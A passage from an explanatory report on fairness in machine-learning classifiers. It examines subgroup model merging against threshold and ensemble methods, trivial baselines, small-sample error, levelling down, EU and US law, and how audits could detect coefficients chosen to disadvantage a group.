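| UTKFace (faces) | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

The new method did better than the other two adjustable methods on all four datasets, though only narrowly on Adult. It took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train as FairBayes. On CelebA, training took about 50 minutes instead of 30, and finding new thresholds afterward took about 0.05 seconds.

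YOTO's poor scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Taufiq and colleagues, who found it as good as separately trained models. Sakata and Fukuchi note that a YOTO network may need to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to perform at its best. The way they selected models may also have lowered YOTO's scores. For FairBayes and their own method, they kept the version with the largest hypervolume on validation data, which was also the metric they reported. For YOTO, they kept the version with the lowest validation loss, because calculating the hypervolume at every stage of training would have taken too long.

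The UTKFace experiment comes closest to a comparison with merging because it uses the same photographs, almost the same age task, and the same two gender groups. But Sakata and Fukuchi used a different network and scaled the hypervolume to the methods in their study, so the merged model can't be added to the table as it stands. It could be added if one merged model were run through their code at ten values of λ. A seven-group comparison would be harder, because their method handles only two groups and does not cover equalized odds.

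### Whether a setting holds on new data

A developer chooses λ, a threshold or any other setting by measuring the gaps between groups on a sample, and the gaps on new data will differ. Taufiq and colleagues tested the same model on two samples from COMPAS, and for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, it looked clearly less fair on one sample than on the other.

One of the methods they use to quantify this error is Hoeffding's inequality, which makes almost no assumptions. If a rate comes from n independent cases, then with 95% probability it lies within

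√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true rate. With a fifth of the D-Lab gender data held out, the sample has about 411 texts about women and 12 about the group "other". The margin is 7 percentage points for women and 39 for "other". To bring it down to 2 points, a developer would need about 4,600 texts about each group, more than the 3,546 in the entire gender set. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and other methods give narrower margins, but none of them can do much with twelve texts.

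All the controls share this difficulty, so a threshold set on twelve texts is no more reliable than a coefficient chosen on them. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues could show how well a choice of λ carries over from validation to test data by publishing the gaps at each value on both. If the gaps changed with λ in the same way on both, a developer could at least rely on the direction of the change.

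### A classifier that ignores some of its own answers

A method for narrowing gaps between groups should do better than a trivial baseline. Fairea, a standard test in software engineering, provides one. As *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) explains, Fairea alters a growing share of a model's predictions and plots the resulting accuracy and gap as a line. A method has a good trade-off if it is more accurate than the line at the same gap. *ABCFair* (2024) describes the line as a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off, yet *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) reports that most existing methods have a poor trade-off when judged against it.

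A simple version works for toxic comments. Keep the classifier's answer with probability α, and otherwise answer "not toxic". If the classifier used to flag 30% of a group's comments, it now flags 30% × α. The same happens to every group's true-positive and false-positive rates, so the DPD and the EOD both shrink to α times their old size. If a share n of the comments is non-toxic, the new accuracy is

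α × (old accuracy) + (1 − α) × n

Such a classifier is unfit to deploy because it narrows the gaps only by missing more toxic comments about every group, and it randomly treats identical comments differently.

For DistilBERT on gender, merging reduced the worst DPD by 54% and the worst EOD by 47%, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The trivial method with α = 0.46 matches the reduction in DPD and exceeds the reduction in EOD. For race, it needs α = 0.42 to match merging's 58% reduction in EOD, and at that value it exceeds merging's 41% reduction in DPD. How much accuracy the trivial method loses depends on how many comments are non-toxic.

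| Share of non-toxic comments | Points of accuracy lost, gender | Points of accuracy lost, race |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 92% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 93% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 94% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Merging, for comparison | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Merging is better than the trivial method below shares of 93.3% for gender and 92.8% for race, and worse above them.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues do not report the true share of non-toxic comments, but their Qwen results give an indirect clue. The jointly fine-tuned Qwen model was about 88.5% accurate on a quarter of the same dataset. If 92% of those comments had been non-toxic, a model that flagged nothing would have beaten it by 3.5 points. Fine-tuning rarely goes that badly, so the share may well be below 88.5%. In that case the trivial method would lose at least 3.3 points on gender, and merging would be clearly better. But Qwen may simply have trained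 poorly, as its LoRA version did, and the DistilBERT test set may have a different mix of comments. Counting the labels in that test set would give the actual share.

For the other two models, the share hardly matters. The trivial method can always give the more common answer, which is right at least half the time. This limits how much accuracy it can lose.

| | α needed | Most accuracy the trivial method can lose | Accuracy merging lost |
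|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, gender | 0.68 | 11.2 points | 12.3 points |
| UTKFace, race | 0.73 | 9.4 points | 12.3 points |
| Qwen, gender | 0.96 | 1.6 points | 7.0 points |

These figures use the midpoints of the published intervals. The margin for UTKFace gender is small enough that sampling error could reverse it if the two age groups were equally common, but the other two margins are wider. On Qwen, the trivial method would also reduce the EOD slightly, whereas merging nearly doubled it. On the face photographs, a developer could have matched the smaller gender gaps that merging produced, and probably kept more accuracy, by replacing about a third of the joint model's answers with the more common age group.

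## Should a model be tailored to groups in this way?

A developer who holds all the data and only wants to narrow the gaps between groups probably has better options, such as adjusting thresholds. Merging makes more sense when groups can't or won't pool their data. Even then, narrowing a gap is worthwhile only if no group gets worse service as a result, and DPD and EOD don't show whether any group does.

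### What merging offers

Suppose three clinics serve different communities and none may send patients' recordings elsewhere. Each could fine-tune its own copy of a speech recogniser and share only the weights. A deployer could then merge the weights and change the scaling coefficient λ without retraining. The clinics would have to agree on a base model and a training schedule, because unequal training gives the groups unequal influence even when they have the same coefficient.

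Separate training also makes it easy for a group to withdraw. In task addition, each vector depends only on the base model and one group's data. If a group withdraws consent, the developer can leave its vector out of the sum. At the same λ, the result is exactly the model they would have built without that group. Injection doesn't have this advantage, because the joint model has already been trained on everyone's data.

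A merged model also needs no group label for new cases, unlike group-specific thresholds, but this limits how far it can tailor its answers. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that giving a model the group label should improve its predictions only if the label adds information about the answer that the other inputs lack. In US census data, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but mattered less for predicting who earned over $50,000.

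A merged model can use such information only if the input reveals the group. Hate speech often does, by naming its target. A single model trained on all the texts could therefore learn different rules for different targets without merging, if it had enough examples of each.

### What it requires

The developer still has to collect group labels. Building a subgroup vector requires examples with both a group label and a task label, and measuring the gaps between groups requires more such examples. Someone also has to choose the categories, and a vector for a catch-all category such as "other" represents no particular group.

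Vectors from small groups are noisy, and the problem is worse for people who belong to several groups, because each combination has less data. The seven gender groups and eight race groups in the D-Lab data make 56 combinations. If the gender group "other" were as common among the 138 texts about Pacific Islanders as it is in the gender data, that combination would contain about two texts. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied one attribute at a time and left combinations of attributes for later work. In the speech study with 18 groups, further training could reduce the errors that remained after merging for people who belong to two groups at once.

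### When the developer may not see the labels

Many developers have no access to demographic data. Kamalaruban and colleagues designed a way for two parties to reduce bias without sharing that data. A developer holds photographs with task labels, such as whether the person is smiling, and a compliance officer holds other photographs labelled by gender. Both start from the same frozen vision model. They exchange only LoRA modules, not their photographs or the final layers that make the predictions.

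Besides subtracting the officer's module, which had no clear benefit, they tried two methods. In adversarial training, the parties take turns: the officer trains a module that makes gender harder to recognise, and the developer trains one for the task. With the orthogonality loss, the officer trains a module to recognise gender, and the developer adds a penalty meant to keep the task module at right angles to it. (The published formula pulls the product of the two modules' matrices towards the identity matrix instead of zero, which would align them. This is presumably a misprint.)

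| Task | Method | Accuracy | DPD | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | Ordinary LoRA | 0.897 | 0.204 | 0.070 |
| | Orthogonality | 0.899 | 0.207 | 0.076 |
| | Adversarial | 0.872 | 0.181 | 0.057 |
| Bald | Ordinary LoRA | 0.983 | 0.086 | 0.433 |
| | Orthogonality | 0.986 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| | Adversarial | 0.950 | 0.128 | 0.025 |
| Smiling | Ordinary LoRA | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.042 |
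| | Orthogonality | 0.932 | 0.145 | 0.042 |
| | Adversarial | 0.901 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Wearing a hat | Ordinary LoRA | 0.985 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| | Orthogonality | 0.986 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| | Adversarial | 0.972 | 0.066 | 0.013 |

The orthogonality loss preserved accuracy but hardly changed the DPD on any task, although Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that it consistently reduces bias. Its only large gain was in recognising baldness, and that gain probably depends on very few people. The published rates imply that the ordinary model labelled roughly one in 3,000 photographs of women as bald, or about five women if half of the roughly 30,000 test photographs show women. Adversarial training lowered the DPD on two tasks, but also lowered accuracy by two to three points.

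Sharing weights does not guarantee privacy either, because a module may reveal information about the people whose data trained it. Kamalaruban and colleagues did not test for such leaks. They suggest adding random noise to the shared modules, but warn that this could make it harder to reduce bias. The same privacy concern applies to subgroup vectors, particularly those from small groups.

### Levelling down

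In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise the usual definition of fairness in machine learning, which is a smaller gap between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Levelling down can meet this definition, even if it makes every group worse off. For example, if a cancer screening system detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a developer can close the gap by making the system miss more cancers in the first group. Some patients in that group then lose the chance of early treatment, and nobody in the second group benefits.

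Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell found that researchers in the field don't measure or report what they would need to justify such losses. They propose minimum rates instead. For example, a system might have to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group, and a developer could meet that standard only by improving the system for any group below that rate.

According to the levelling-down objection, if equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, which strikes many people as absurd. The objection seems to rely on the principle that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) challenges that principle. For instance, many people think it is bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even if no other arrangement would be better for anyone. An egalitarian can also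 treat equality as one value among several, so that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. This answers the philosophical objection, but it doesn't justify a hospital missing cancers for the sake of equality.

Another reply is that decision-makers owe people equal treatment, whether or not it improves outcomes. This is more persuasive for a court or a benefits office than for a comment filter. Levelling down can also be easier to defend when groups compete for something scarce. If moderators can check only 1,000 flagged comments a day, flagging fewer comments about one group leaves more time to check comments about the others. Without such a limit, missing more hate speech about men doesn't help women.

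A gap between groups can be narrowed without making any group worse off. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (FAccT 2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues averaged the predictions of up to 20 networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, averaging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men, the worse-served group, and by 0.7 points for women. The averaging used no group labels.

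On chest X-rays, averaging networks improved accuracy for women so much that it surpassed accuracy for men. The gap was smallest with three networks and then widened again, although accuracy kept rising for both sexes. A developer who looked only at the gap would have stopped at three networks and chosen a system that was less accurate for everyone.

The same experiments cast doubt on whether equal weighting is neutral. Blond hair was harder to recognise in men, and training on a set with 80% men gave a gap between the groups 3.4 points smaller than training on a balanced set, with slightly higher overall accuracy. For subgroup merging, this suggests the best coefficients may favour the group with the harder task. Claucich and colleagues judged difficulty by how well models trained on balanced data did on each group, which they acknowledge is a rough measure.

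### Identical gaps, different harms

Suppose two groups have 100 comments each, of which 50 are hateful. A developer compares the joint model with two merged models.

| | Joint model | Merged model 1 | Merged model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments missed, A | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Hateful comments missed, B | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Harmless comments flagged, A | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless comments flagged, B | 5 | 10 | 2 |
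| Accuracy, A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy, B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DPD | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| EOD | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two merged models have the same DPD and EOD, and the same accuracy for each group, so only the error rates for each group distinguish them. The first catches eight more hateful comments about B than the joint model does, but also flags more harmless comments. The second levels down in detecting hate speech, because it misses eight more hateful comments about A than the joint model does and catches no more about B.

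Requiring a true-positive rate of at least 0.85 for every group would rule out the joint model and the second merged model. A maximum false-positive rate would also be needed, since a classifier that flags everything would meet this requirement. If that maximum were 0.15, the first merged model would fail too.

### Unequal results from a good model

Reporting each group's results can also mislead. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, because the groups' data differ. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful comments and passes 95% of harmless ones in every group. If half of the comments about group A are hateful but only a fifth of those about group B are, its accuracy is 87.5% for A and 92% for B. This gap comes entirely from the different shares of hateful comments.

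Pfohl and colleagues also recommend reweighting the whole test set to resemble one group in some respect, such as its share of hateful comments, and comparing the model's performance on the reweighted set with its performance on that group. In the example, reweighting to match B gives an accuracy of 0.92, so the difference disappears. If a difference remained, it would need an explanation other than the property used for reweighting.

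A model that has learned the task poorly can pass some versions of this comparison, so an evaluator should still look at the error rates themselves. If the test data don't represent the comments the model will encounter, both the ordinary and reweighted results may be wrong unless the evaluator knows how the sample was skewed. For a hate-speech dataset, that means knowing how the researchers chose the texts.

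### European law

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or gender, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 4a*. A vector trained on speakers labelled by race would therefore fall under these restrictions, while one trained on speakers labelled as men or women would fall under the ordinary data protection rules.

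The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that provision, Article 10(5), and replaced it with Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A comment filter would probably fall among those other systems. For these newly covered parties, the article permits the use of such data but creates no duty to look for bias. All of the following conditions apply:

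- The use is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
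- The developer's records explain why the use was strictly necessary.

In January 2026, before the amendment passed, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The amendment also postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

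How Article 4a applies to merged weights is unsettled in at least three respects.

It is unclear whether a task vector counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone could recover personal information from a subgroup vector, the duty to delete might cover the vector too, and the developer could then no longer use it to change λ. The ban on giving other parties access might also stop clinics from exchanging vectors.

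Strict necessity may also be hard to show. A developer would have to explain why correcting the bias required fine-tuning a model on each group's sensitive data. The evidence that merging narrows gaps is mixed, which weakens the developer's case, particularly if the same data could be used just to measure the gaps and then choose a threshold.

Article 4a may not apply to some hate-speech data, because a text that insults an ethnic group in general isn't necessarily information about an identifiable person, whereas a voice recording or face photograph labelled with the person's ethnicity clearly is. Article 4a also covers only the use of data. Discrimination law determines whether treating groups differently is lawful.

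### American law

US law on this depends on who makes the decision and what it is about. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific thresholds on a hiring test would violate this rule. A merged model seems safer because it scores everyone with the same weights and cutoff, but the rule also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" on these grounds, and a court might apply that to a coefficient that an employer chose in order to change the results by race.

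When λ is chosen may matter too. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Choosing λ before deployment resembles designing a test, while changing it after seeing which applicants passed is closer to what New Haven did.

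Public bodies also face constitutional limits. Courts allow a government to classify people by race only if this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court found that race-conscious university admissions failed that test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The standard for sex is less strict, so a public agency might be freer to merge vectors by gender than by race. But it isn't clear that using race to train a model counts as classifying the people it later scores. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that considering race while building a model is not automatically unlawful discrimination.

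Employers can also be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group, which gives them a reason to narrow gaps. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not repeal the part of Title VII that lets individuals sue. None of these employment rules covers a private platform's comment filter.

### Setting the coefficients against a group

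Someone who controls the coefficients could also choose them to make a model work worse for a group. They would not need access to the training data, and the result would look like any other set of weights. Because subgroup vectors overlap, it would be as hard to harm only one group as to help only one.

None of the merging studies discussed so far was designed to harm a group, though someone may still have done this. In the closest result, injecting the Native American vector unintentionally widened the gaps while accuracy stayed almost the same. Solans, Biggio and Castillo showed in 2020 that a related attack, adding corrupted examples to the training data, could make a classifier less fair.

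Overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect harm to a small group. Texts about trans women make up 4% of the D-Lab gender data, so if accuracy for that group fell by 30 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.3 points. The DPD might not change at all, because a model that missed ten more hateful comments about a group and flagged ten more harmless ones would still flag the same share of comments about that group. The EOD would usually reveal this, but not if every group's error rates got worse by the same amount.

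An audit that could detect both deliberate harm and accidental levelling down would report:

- each group's accuracy, flagging rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, with the number of test cases behind each rate
- the same figures for the joint model on the same test cases, and the changes between the two models
- margins of error for those changes
- results for combinations of groups, wherever there are enough cases
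- the coefficients, how the developer chose them, and the results at neighbouring values

The auditor should use test data that the developer did not choose, and should test the exact weights in use, because anyone with the vectors can change λ after the audit.

Case counts matter most for the groups at greatest risk. Suppose a group's true-positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If the auditor tests the two models on separate samples, each sample needs about 80 hateful texts about that group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both models on the same texts usually requires fewer. The D-Lab test set has only about 30 texts about trans women, including harmless ones.
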